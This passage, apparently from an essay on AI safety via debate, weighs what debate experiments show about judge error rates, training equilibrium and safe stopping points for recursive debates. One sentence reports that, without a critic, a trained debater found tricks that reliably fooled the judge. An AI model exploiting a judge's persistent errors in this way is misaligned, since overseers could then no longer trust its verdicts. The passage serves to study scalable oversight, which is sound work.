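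Accuracy by round is also a poor substitute for error by depth. In the story debates, the judge answered the same question whether after one round or six, but the depth condition concerns the judge's error rate on the smaller claims that Bob's random choices reach. The rewinding experiment on handwritten digits doesn't provide this error rate either, because nobody chose the pixels to mislead the judge.

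The evidence about equilibrium is better. Kenton and colleagues paired each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. For roughly the first 40% of training, later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, with no clear sign of the debaters cycling through strategies. This suggests the debaters had stopped improving against each other, but a better strategy that neither had tried might still exist.

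The training runs also show that some of the judge's errors are persistent, because without a critic Alice found tricks that worked reliably. If every error had been fresh, averaging eight verdicts would have removed much of the noise and left her little to exploit. None of these experiments measured how often the judge was wrong when the same recursive debates were stopped after one, two and three divisions, so they give no value of $\eta_m$ for choosing a safe stopping point.
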